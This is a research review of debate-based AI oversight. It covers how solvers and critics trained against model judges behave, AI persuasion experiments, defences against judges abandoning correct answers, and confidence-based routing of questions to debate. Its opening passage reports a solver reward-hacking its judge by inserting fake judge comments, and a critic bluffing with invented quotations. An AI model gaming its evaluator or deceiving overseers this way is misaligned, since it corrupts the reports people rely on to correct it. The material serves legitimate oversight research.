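Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed and inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth.

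With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers, which is only about two percentage points. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak. Someone training a model on questions without known answers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, and so would not know when to stop.

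They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The model learned to fool this judge faster. A critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, bringing accuracy close to what the stronger judge achieved with a critic alone. The stronger judge gained nothing from the reply.

Elasky and colleagues found that letting the other side reply to the critic added nothing, even with weak judges, but their critics had not been trained to win. The trained critic facing the weakened judge often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution and accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A judge that cannot check such claims probably needs the other side to answer them.

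The same training shows how a stronger critic could increase losses. In early trials without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, which means the judge was rejecting correct solutions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably produce this result unless something restrains the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented it but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. In a similar experiment they cite, by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

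Training also changed a critic that started out honest. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Late in training it rarely conceded, because it was rewarded only for defeating the solver. Results with an untrained critic that is free to agree, like the one Elasky and colleagues used, may therefore not hold once the critic is trained.

Even a critic that can tell whether a solution is correct does not necessarily convince the judge. The critic learned to judge solutions accurately when the researchers trained it as a classifier on the correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the frozen judge to the right verdict.

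### AI that out-persuades experts

Human judges also face more persuasive systems. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including a group of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the policy issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win cash prizes. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did.

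The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. These limits cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75).

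People also had trouble recognising false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied (r = 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues studied opinions about policy, which have no correct answer, so people could not be moved from a right answer to a wrong one. Their setting also resembles consultancy more than debate, since nobody argued for the other side.

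A study of conspiracy theories comes closer to testing the loss of true beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size was not significant, so arguing for the truth gave the AI no clear advantage on average. However, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

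Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, raised belief in the theories by 23.2 and 20.9 points, compared with 11.9 for the standard GPT-4o in an earlier experiment. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote the theories, it mostly refused, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Persuasive ability and willingness to mislead can thus change separately.

A shift of 23 points would overturn a correct belief held with just over 70% confidence, if confident people moved as far as unsure ones. Confident people may well move less, but Costello and colleagues did not test this, because they chose theories that people were undecided about.

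Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the amount it raised belief in conspiracies to 4.6 points and barely changed how much it lowered belief when debunking them. This is encouraging for open consultancy, where the operator can give such instructions. But the AI could mislead without false claims. In the unrestricted experiments, belief still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, because the AI picked suggestive facts and left out the context. Verified quotations therefore only partly protect a debate judge.

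### Right answers under stronger attack

The conspiracy experiments also give some evidence that an opponent can protect people. After the AI had argued for a theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. A debate would not always work so well, because in these experiments the rebuttal came last and the researchers had told people that the first AI had misled them. A debate judge must work out which side is misleading.

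These results suggest that as AI improves, judges in assigned consultancy will be talked out of right answers more often. In debate, the risk depends largely on whether the side defending the right answer improves as fast as the side attacking it. If one debater can make three times as many claims as the other, the judge may wrongly take this as a sign that its case is stronger. Giving both sides the same model and word limit removes that imbalance, but it does not ensure that the right answer is easier to defend than the wrong one.

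A more capable judge has more right answers to lose, but it may also be better at checking an objection, as the Qwen judge was when it built its own test. If it can't check the objection, whether it keeps its right answer depends on how well the other debater defends that answer.

None of these experiments varied debater strength while measuring the loss rate on known questions. Khan and colleagues varied debater strength, but with judges who were nearly guessing. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured how well verdicts matched the truth during training, but not what the judge would have concluded alone. An operator who upgrades a debater should therefore measure the loss rate again, even if the new model is more accurate, by giving the same judge the same known questions with the old and new debaters.

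## Making a judge harder to argue out of a correct answer

An operator can preserve all of a judge's correct initial answers by ignoring any changes the judge makes after the debate, but this also discards every correction. Most defences involve the same tradeoff to a lesser degree, so each needs to be measured by both how many correct answers it preserves and how many corrections it prevents.

How much each is worth depends on *p*, the judge's unassisted accuracy. If a defence lowers the loss rate by Δ*l* and the gain rate by Δ*g*, it raises accuracy by

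*p*Δ*l* − (1 − *p*)Δ*g*

Preventing losses is therefore worth more when the judge is accurate alone.

### Weighting the first answer

The operator can record the judge's first answer and confidence before the debate, then let software decide how far the debate should move the final answer. Let *o*₁ be the odds the judge gives its first answer beforehand and *o*₂ the odds it gives that answer afterwards. The software applies only part of the change:

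final odds = *o*₁ × (*o*₂/*o*₁)^*k*

With *k* = 1 the judge's new opinion stands, and with *k* = 0 the debate has no effect. The judge who was 90% sure of A treated a 2:1 transcript as 20:1 evidence for B, which moved the odds for A from 9:1 to 9:20. With *k* = ½, the twentyfold shift shrinks to about 4.5-fold, so the final odds are about 2:1 for A and the judge still favors A.

The software does not know which first answers are wrong, so it makes corrections harder too. A judge who is 80% sure has odds of 4 to 1, and a lower *k* raises the strength of evidence needed to overturn the answer. Here is an invented example with 100 such questions:

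| *k* | Opposing evidence needed, as the judge sees it | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 12 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 78% |
| ½ | 16 to 1 | 4 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82% |
| ⅓ | 64 to 1 | 1 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 81% |
| 0 | No evidence is enough | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |

A moderate weight does best here because the transcripts that impress the judge most are also the most reliable. If the judge were equally impressed by good and bad cases, *k* = 0 would be best.

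Doing this outside the judge lets the operator try different weights on stored answers without rerunning anything. Repeating the first answer in the judge's prompt is harder to control, because just seeing that answer can make a model more confident in it, as Kumaran and colleagues found.

The formula needs real probabilities, so the operator must first convert confidence ratings using questions with known answers. If answers rated 80 are right 65% of the time, a rating of 80 should count as 65%. Ratings given after a debate carry some information. Carro and colleagues found that people who had read debates were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85, which was the case for 27.6% of judgments. Their public data include ratings from before and after the debate, so anyone could try the weighting on them.

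### Checking one claim

When debate helped the model judges in Elasky and colleagues' study, it usually gave them something small to check, such as an input to trace through a program or a pattern that a puzzle's solution had to match. An operator can ask for such a check directly by instructing the judge to name the claim its verdict depends on, test it in a way neither debater has, write down the result and only then decide.

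The test has to be new because a judge can run many checks without learning anything. In the tree-building problem, the wrong solution passed every check that the judge ran without a critic.

The evidence that instructing a judge to check claims helps is indirect. Judges that checked claims did better than judges that summarised them, but they were also more capable models, and nobody compared the same judge with and without the instruction. The weakest judges checked least and made more reasoning errors when they did check. A judge can also invent the result of a check, as the gpt-oss judge did. If a claim is about code, the operator should run the code instead of relying on the judge to predict the output.

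For human judges, Liu and colleagues mention checklists, explicit decision criteria and training as proposed remedies for bias, but did not test them. In their experiment, rhetorical style shifted participants' verdicts even though participants did a practice round with feedback, had to wait a minimum time on each speech before moving on, and earned a bonus for naming the right culprit in a detective story.

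### When a few checks make things worse

Giving the judge a fact-checker sounds like a safe improvement, but a small experiment in 2026 found that a limited number of checks helped the dishonest side. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented worlds, three times each. Only the debaters could read the descriptions of the worlds. After reading a transcript, the judge could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported particular statements. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

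| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

For the larger judge, one check raised dishonest wins from 6 to 28 out of 318. The smaller judge's increase with one check could easily be due to chance. The 20-check result comes from only 39 debates, so it is weak evidence that enough checks solve the problem.

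The researcher read the debates that a judge got right without fact-checks and wrong with them. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors came from misleading answers by the fact-checker. In one debate, the judge asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description confirmed the payment but did not mention a dispute, and the fact-checker answered no instead of "not addressed". This undermined an honest debater whose main point was true. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the debater's whole case.

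These judges knew nothing about the invented worlds, so the experiment shows judges reversing correct verdicts after a debate, not abandoning answers they already knew. But both mistakes could happen on any question. Before allowing checks, the operator should test how often the fact-checker rejects true statements. The operator should also have the judge say, before each check, what each possible result would imply.

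### Sceptical prompts

Telling a judge to be sceptical can make it reject right answers as readily as wrong ones, even though it seems the easiest defence. Elasky and colleagues encouraged scepticism in their original judge prompt. When they compared it with a simpler prompt, they found that the sceptical wording made the judge reject many more correct solutions and did little to stop it accepting wrong ones.

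The prompt's wording also distorted the comparison between protocols. For the Qwen3.5 pair, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points of macro-F1 with the sceptical prompt and by 7.3 points with the simpler one. Part of the larger gap arose because the sceptical prompt lowered the consultancy score.

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found a similar effect among small judges marking other models' solutions. When Phi-4-mini was told to be strict and allowed to reason before answering, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% because it marked more correct solutions as wrong. The same instruction lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points when it had to answer in one word. Qwen3-14B's accuracy hardly changed in either case. These judges could see the reference answer, so a judge without one might be easier to sway.

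More balanced wording has done less harm but has not helped much. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, asked models multiple-choice questions and then made three appeals against each first answer, arguing for a wrong option if the model had been right and for the right option if it had been wrong. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B to accept correct information and avoid being swayed by incorrect information. On knowledge questions, the loss rate (the share of right answers the model gave up) only fell from 96.7% to 94.8%, and the gain rate (the share of wrong answers it corrected) stayed near 99%. On questions about safe behaviour, the gain rate rose from 71.7% to 87.3% and the loss rate fell from 94.2% to 81.1%, which is still so high that the model would be useless as a judge.

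Reminding models that only correctness matters may not help either. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, told models in a group discussion that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce how often the models gave up right answers, and in many cases they did so more often.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step before choosing an answer. This either lowered accuracy or made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that weak judges followed their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the debaters. Showing the judges up to six worked examples did not significantly help either.

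In newer results, whether reasoning helps a judge depends on the task. Laddha and colleagues compared one-word verdicts with verdicts given after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. On mathematics, 8 of 13 judges did better with one-word verdicts, perhaps because they only had to match a final answer to the reference. On general reasoning, 8 of 13 did better when they reasoned first. Qwen3-4B improved from 71.4% to 94.6% on one set of questions about what a pronoun refers to.

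Neither study settles what a current judge should do with a debate. Kenton and colleagues used old models, and Laddha and colleagues had models judge single solutions with the answer in view. The debate-training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues is closer to this case. Their judge became easier to fool without private reasoning, though they also shortened its response. Reasoning probably protects a judge that uses it to test an objection, but it could hurt one that convinces itself of a counterexample that doesn't exist. An operator can check whether reasoning helps by running the judge on the same transcripts with and without it.

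### Training a judge to resist and to accept

Fine-tuning can change a judge more than prompting does, and its effect depends heavily on the training examples. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes a simple template in which the model sees a question and a persuasive message, names the rhetorical tactic, and repeats the correct answer. The message never gives a good reason to change the answer, so a model could do perfectly by learning to reject every challenge, without learning to tell a good one from a bad one.

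Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, built training data that reward both. Two small models discussed trivia questions. At each turn, the researchers generated several alternative replies, so every conversation branched into a tree. They scored each reply by whether its answer was correct and by how many correct answers followed from it:

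score of a reply = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, + the scores of all direct replies to it

They then paired alternative replies to the same message and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. Sometimes that reply rejected a wrong suggestion, and sometimes it accepted a right one. Examples of rejection were more common, so they balanced the two kinds.

Tan and colleagues later used a similar idea. They trained Llama-3.1-8B either on refutations of misleading appeals alone or on those plus acceptances of corrections. The table puts both studies in terms of losses and gains, with the break-even accuracy worked out from them:

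| Model and test | Training | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, trivia | None | 45.5% | 61.5% | 57% |
| | Accept only | 58.3% | 66.2% | 53% |
| | Resist only | 49.3% | 13.7% | 22% |
| | Balanced | 19.6% | 68.7% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | None | 72.9% | 59.2% | 45% |
| | Resist only | 45.3% | 19.4% | 30% |
| | Balanced | 38.3% | 60.2% | 61% |
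| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 51% |
| | Resist only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 69% |
| | Balanced | 73.5% | 89.4% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | None | 94.2% | 71.7% | 43% |
| | Resist only | 0.7% | 1.2% | 65% |
| | Balanced | 14.0% | 70.3% | 83% |

Training the model only to resist persuasion removed most of the corrections in every case. It also failed to reduce losses for the 70B model, whose results varied widely between training runs. In some runs, that model learned to refuse to answer. The trivia figures only approximate loss and gain rates, because the researchers supplied the first answer in the conversation and the model might not have given it on its own.

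Break-even accuracy is not enough to choose a defence, as the knowledge rows show. Resist-only training has the higher break-even accuracy there, but the model was only about 37% accurate alone, so it had many errors to correct. At the measured rates, balanced training would raise its accuracy by about 28 points and resist-only training by about 7.

The order reverses on the safety questions. Both kinds of training raised the model's unassisted accuracy to about 90%. From that level, three appeals against every first answer would lower the balanced model's accuracy by nearly five points and the stubborn model's by about half a point. These losses should be smaller in a real debate, where one side defends the judge's first answer. A stubborn judge is hard to mislead, but holding a debate for it is hardly worthwhile because it rarely changes its answer.

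Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that the probabilities their trained 8B model assigned to its current answer and to the proposed one predicted about 96% of its decisions about whether to switch. How confident the other speaker sounded had no significant effect. An operator wants a judge to decide this way on questions where it has some relevant knowledge, but this should help less when a common misconception makes the wrong answer look more probable.

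Neither study trained a judge on debates between opposing advocates. Kenton and colleagues suggest that limited training of this kind might let debate beat direct answering, since models have much more practice at answering questions than at judging debates. The training questions need known answers, and the operator should test the judge on topics outside the training set.

### Votes

A panel can protect against one judge's mistake if the others don't make the same one. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining people's verdicts into group votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When votes counted in proportion to confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

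Most of that improvement came from the debates. Individual accuracy among the same 219 people rose from 47.5% to 60.7%. Voting exaggerates whatever tendency the individuals already have. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability *q*, their majority is right with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. With the individual figures above, this gives about 46% before the debates and 66% after, close to what Carro and colleagues observed. Voting therefore lowered accuracy before the debates and raised it afterward. Compared with individual verdicts after the debate, a simple vote added only about two points.

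Votes help less when judges share their errors. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, *K* judges reduce random error only as much as this number of independent judges:

*K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

At *r* = 0.95, which is typical of repeated samples from Yang and colleagues' Qwen3 judges, three judges are equivalent to 1.03 independent ones and seven to 1.04. Judgments from different models can also overlap heavily. Laddha and colleagues tested all ten three-judge panels from their five best models, and the best panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

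Carro and colleagues tested panels of model judges, giving some members of a panel true background beliefs and others false ones. No panel method significantly improved the judges' overall accuracy. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the accuracy of majority votes went from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, and that of confidence-weighted votes went from 52.5% to 55.3%. Seven copies were not significantly better than three.

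### Deliberation

Letting judges discuss their verdicts exposes them to a second round of persuasion. Carro and colleagues had groups of two to four people read a debate and then discuss it for up to ten minutes. On average, the discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

Requiring panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). The drop came mainly from panels in which most judges held a true background belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

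Judges tended to follow the majority. In panels that did not have to agree, judges in the minority after the debate switched 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When agreement was required, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges who were right gave up the correct answer in 25.8% of cases, despite having been slightly more confident than those who were wrong, who adopted it in 17.7%. The difference was not significant once Carro and colleagues controlled for confidence, so it is only weak evidence that wrong positions are more persuasive.

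Panels drawn from five different models did better. In panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), and judges in the minority switched to right answers more often than they abandoned them. These panels had started at 61.3% before the debate, so the overall gain was only 3 percentage points. Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed panels different demographic personas, which may account for some of the benefit.

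Mixing models does not reliably help. Wynn and colleagues had groups of three small models answer questions, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers over two rounds. They tried ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three datasets. In 21 of the 30 cases, a vote after the discussion was less accurate than a vote on the first answers. The largest drop was 12 points, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral models on MMLU. Models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, and were most likely to give up a right answer when no other model in the group agreed with it.

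These models were answering questions, but the results for judging are similar. When Laddha and colleagues had three judges criticise each other's verdicts, every panel did worse than its best member alone, by 0.7 to 3.3 points in the best configurations. They think a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread easily. Feng and colleagues suggest that an early argument can also anchor the rest of the discussion, whether or not it is right.

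Balanced training reduces this problem. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired a strong Llama model with a weaker one, speaking order could lower the pair's accuracy by 82% of the gap between the two models. After the strong model had balanced training, the drop shrank to 18% of the gap. An operator without a specially trained judge should collect each verdict privately, store it before any discussion, and count the private votes unless tests show that discussion improves them.

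### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on the first answer | Fewer | Fewer | Follows from the formula; needs testing on debates |
| Checking one decisive claim | Fewer if the check is sound | Possibly more | Comparison of different judges by Elasky and colleagues |
| A few yes-or-no checks | More | Unknown | One small experiment with a hidden text |
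| Sceptical prompt | Often more | Few extra | Elasky and colleagues; Laddha and colleagues |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Varies | Varies | Depends on the judge and task |
| Training only to resist | Usually far fewer | Far fewer | Stengel-Eskin and colleagues; Tan and colleagues |
| Balanced training | Fewer | Similar or slightly fewer in most tests | The same two studies, using conversations |
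| Private votes | Fewer if errors differ | More if errors differ | Small benefit for people, none clear for models |
| Deliberation | Often more | Varies | Worst with forced consensus; better in one set of mixed panels |

### Testing a defence

The operator should test a defence separately on questions the judge reliably gets right alone and on those it reliably gets wrong. For a model judge, repeated sampling can identify both groups, and questions it only sometimes gets right form a third. The judge should read the same transcripts with and without the defence, so that any difference comes from the defence rather than from better or worse arguments.

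Suppose that, without the defence, a judge abandons 30 of 200 correct answers and corrects 40 of 100 wrong ones. With the defence, it abandons 12 and corrects 20. The defence cuts the share of correct answers abandoned by 9 percentage points and the share of wrong answers corrected by 20, so it raises accuracy if the judge alone is right on more than 20/29, or 69%, of questions. For a judge that is 85% accurate alone, the defence adds about 4.7 points.

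But that judge is still more accurate answering alone. Debate lowers its accuracy by about 6.8 points without the defence and by 2.1 points with it. A defence therefore has to beat both the undefended protocol and the judge answering alone. If the operator tunes a setting such as *k*, the final comparison also needs questions that weren't used for tuning.

When nobody knows the right answers, the operator can use Suttle and Lillis's method of checking whether verdicts change when a more or less skilful advocate argues the same side. A good defence should make the verdict depend less on the advocate's skill. However, a judge that ignores the arguments entirely would pass this test perfectly, so the test can't replace questions with known answers.

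The last test should use debaters that know about the defence and try to get around it. A judge trained to spot emotional appeals may have no defence against an invented quotation, and if a judge checks only one claim, a debater can lead it to check the wrong one.

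## Deciding which questions should get debate

When debate helps a judge on some questions and harms it on others, the operator can hold debates only on the questions where it helps. Nobody knows in advance which of the judge's answers are wrong, so the operator needs another signal to choose those questions. Most systems use confidence.

### The rule

The operator first converts the judge's confidence in its own answer into a calibrated probability *c*, so that answers with *c* = 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Among questions with the same *c*, that number is also the judge's unassisted accuracy. The break-even formula then applies directly, and a debate should raise accuracy only when

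*c* < *g*/(*g* + *l*)

where *g* is the gain rate and *l* is the loss rate. In consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4 had a loss rate of 13.6% and a gain rate of 23.4%, which puts the threshold at about 63%.

Suppose a judge with these rates has to answer 1,000 questions. It is 95% accurate on 600 of them and 55% accurate on the other 400, and its confidence reflects the difference. Alone, it gets 570 + 220 = 790 right. If it gets help on every question, it gives up about 78 right answers in the sure group and corrects only 7 wrong ones. In the unsure group it gives up about 30 and corrects 42. The table adds the same calculation for two other sets of rates from the experiments by Carro and colleagues:

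| Rates taken from | Break-even accuracy | Right alone | Right with help on everything | Right with help on the unsure 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 63% | 790 | 732 | 802 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 63% | 790 | 745 | 799 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 97% | 790 | 872 | 865 |

Choosing which questions to debate is worthwhile only for judges that give up right answers. For Claude, debating every question is worse than debating none, and debating selectively is slightly better than either. GPT-5.2 almost never gave up a right answer, so under the rule even the questions it is 95% sure of go to debate.

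The calculation assumes that the gain and loss rates are the same whether or not the judge is sure of its answer, which may be wrong. A confident judge should be harder to talk out of a right answer, though in the COVID-19 experiment this held only for consultancy. Its errors may also be harder to correct. At 95% accuracy and a gain rate of 23.4%, debate breaks even at a loss rate of 1.2%, so a judge that rarely abandons confident answers could gain from debate on every question. The operator should therefore measure both rates and apply the rule separately for each band of confidence.

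### Cost and unequal harm

In the example, 400 calls to the protocol produce 12 more right answers, or one for every 33 calls. If each call costs a share *k* of what a right answer is worth, the threshold falls to

*g*/(*g* + *l*) − *k*/(*g* + *l*)

With Claude's consultancy rates, the threshold falls from 63% to about 61% if help must raise accuracy by at least 1 percentage point to be worth giving. If the required gain is just over 3 points, even the unsure group is no longer worth helping.

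The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad. When the judge decides whether to accept another model's answer, accepting a wrong answer may do harm *A*, while rejecting a right one does harm *R*. If the judge is about to accept, help can prevent the first kind of harm or cause the second. The judge should get help when its confidence is below

*gA*/(*gA* + *lR*)

If it is about to reject, the two harms swap places, and the threshold is *gR*/(*gR* + *lA*). Suppose accepting a wrong answer is five times as harmful as rejecting a right one. With the same rates, the judge should get help on acceptances it is less than 90% sure of. The threshold for rejections is 26%, so no rejection should get help, because a judge choosing between two verdicts is always at least 50% sure. An operator who uses these formulas should measure the rates separately for acceptances and rejections, because a judge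 may be easier to persuade in one direction.

### Tests of selective debate

In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) tested selective debate on 2,407 pairs of passages from student essays. The task was to decide whether one passage supports the other, attacks it or has no relation to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the probability of each label. If the highest probability was below a threshold, two copies of Flash argued for the two most likely labels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the final label.

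Debating every pair changed 249 labels for the better and 236 for the worse. Debating only the 332 pairs (14%) on which the first model was at most 70% sure changed 84 for the better and 48 for the worse. By subtraction, debating the remaining pairs changed 165 for the better and 188 for the worse. Macro-F1 across the three labels was 0.585 with selective debate, 0.561 with debate on every pair and 0.562 with no debate.

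The benefit on uncertain pairs is fairly convincing, since a split of 84 to 48 would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002 if the pairs are independent). The harm on the others is less certain. In the band where the first model's output most clearly favored one label, debate changed 49 labels, about 30 (62%) for the worse and 19 for the better, but a split that size could easily be chance.

Baba and Chudziak also chose the 70% threshold after seeing the test results, which biases the 0.585 score upward. The best threshold also depends on the measure. Weighted F1, which gives common labels more weight, was higher when they debated 48% of the pairs. Macro-F1 gives a third of its weight to attacks, of which there were only 42.

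The counts compare the final labels with those of the first model, which was not the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.578 when it labelled every pair directly and 0.561 after debating every pair. Selective debate scored 0.007 higher than asking the judge directly, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance.

*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used a more cooperative format. One model answers a question, and its confidence score is the average probability of the words it wrote. If the score exceeds a threshold, the answer is final. Otherwise, two more models answer, all three revise their answers after reading each other's answers and confidence scores, and a vote on the revised answers determines the final one.

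The clearest benefit of selective discussion was that it used fewer model calls, averaging between 1.0 and 3.2 per question, compared with six for full discussion. The effect on accuracy was small and uneven. On 229 questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.74% whether it always or never held a discussion, and 71.18% when it did so selectively, a difference of one question. Two of the five models did worse with selective discussion than with full discussion.

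Discussion cannot fully explain at least one of the improvements over a single model in that test. Llama-3.3-70B got five more questions right than it did alone, but its average of 1.07 calls implies that only three questions went to discussion. The prompts for the first answer may have differed. The threshold is a problem here too. The scores Eo and colleagues give for three candidate thresholds match the accuracies on the test questions, which suggests that they chose the threshold using those questions.

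A better comparison adds the same confidence check to existing formats. One format, in which two models take opposing sides and a moderator decides, is close to debate between two advocates. Skipping it on about half of the questions or more raised accuracy from 79.0% to 79.9% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 73.8% to 76.9% for Qwen-2.5-72B, gains of two and seven questions out of 229. Both results are in the same direction as those of Baba and Chudziak, but neither study establishes how large a gain to expect on new questions.

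### Routing between people and AI

The same logic works with the roles reversed, when an AI gives the first verdict and people take over where it is unsure. Jain and colleagues did this when fact-checking their 1,918 sentences. They sampled the AI 50 times per sentence and used the share of samples that agreed as its confidence. People decided the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI decided the rest.

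The combination was 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone (p = 0.012) and 80.6% for people, using majority votes. It was more accurate because the AI's accuracy fell to 60.5% on the 280 sentences, while people still got 71.3% right. When people also saw search results and quotations, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%, although some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds and may have improved with practice.

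Jain and colleagues did not use separate data to choose the threshold, and they list this as a limitation. The limitation probably matters less here than in the debate studies, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea again on a wider set of tasks. They fitted their thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 60%. The best method scored 69.3%, only 0.4 points more than GPT-5-mini alone, a difference of about four questions out of 952. The study was far too small to detect a gain of that size.

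People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so there was little to gain from using people's answers instead. The model's confidence scores were also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, it scored 37.7% and people scored 35.2%. Because the two made different mistakes, picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 53.3%.

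### Confident errors

The main objection to the rule is that it never sends the judge's confident errors to debate. In the 1,000-question example, 30 of the judge's 210 errors are in the sure group, and selective invocation leaves all 30 in place. That is the right choice for overall accuracy, since debating the group would fix 7 errors and create 78. But oversight exists largely to catch mistakes that nobody suspects, and an average over all questions counts those the same as any other mistake.

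Errors in verdicts the AI is confident about can make up much of the total. In the fact-checking test, the AI's accuracies imply about 236 errors. People checked 280 sentences, which contained 111 of those errors. The other 125, more than half, were in confident verdicts, which no person reviewed under the routing rule.

Confidence is least useful when the judge holds a false belief. Among the people who read debates in Carro and colleagues' experiments, 181 held a true general belief about their topic and 143 held a false one. Before reading the debates, those with a true belief got 65% of the specific questions right, and those with a false belief got 28%. Average confidence was about 59 out of 100 in both groups. A rule based on confidence would have treated the two groups alike, although the misinformed group had far more to gain.

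Confidence was a much worse guide to accuracy when a model's prompt gave it a false belief. Before debate, Claude Sonnet 4 had an average confidence of 87 and an accuracy of 91% with a true belief, compared with 83 and 13% with a false one. Calibration can't fix this, because it would lower confidence in both groups to about 52% and send nearly every question to debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was 94 even when a false belief had made nearly all its answers wrong, so sending only low-confidence answers to debate would probably have prevented most of the 40 corrections it made afterward. These figures are an extreme case, because an instruction to hold a belief may produce more confidence than an ordinary misconception would.

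Xu and colleagues found a similar failure without planting any beliefs. Three of their datasets tested whether GPT-5-mini could detect deception, including sabotage by an AI agent. On these tasks, which are the closest to what oversight is for, the model's confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones (an AUROC of about 0.50, where 1 would mean perfect separation).

Other confidence results from Carro and colleagues give little support to the rule. People's confidence after a debate was a useful sign of whether they were right, but that rating comes too late to help an operator decide whether to hold the debate. It could instead help the operator decide which verdicts need a further check.

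People's confidence beforehand was a weaker predictor of how much debate helped them. Less confident people gained about four points more from debate whether the researchers split the group at the median, at 50 or at 70, but the difference was never significant (all p > 0.15). The three splits use the same people, so their agreement provides little extra evidence.

The objection is stronger if the AI can influence the judge's confidence. A judge who reads a polished solution before giving a rating may be confident because of the polish, and the critic will then not review the solution. If training rewards the AI based on the judge's verdicts, the AI could learn to write solutions that have this effect. The operator can reduce the risk by recording the judge's answer and confidence before showing the judge anything from the AI.

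### Random audits

One reply is to debate a random sample of the confident answers anyway. Suppose the operator audits 60 of the 600 confident answers, which should include about 3 errors. At Claude's consultancy rates, help would reverse an average of 0.7 of those errors, along with about 8 right answers. If the operator accepted these reversals as final, the audit would lower accuracy.

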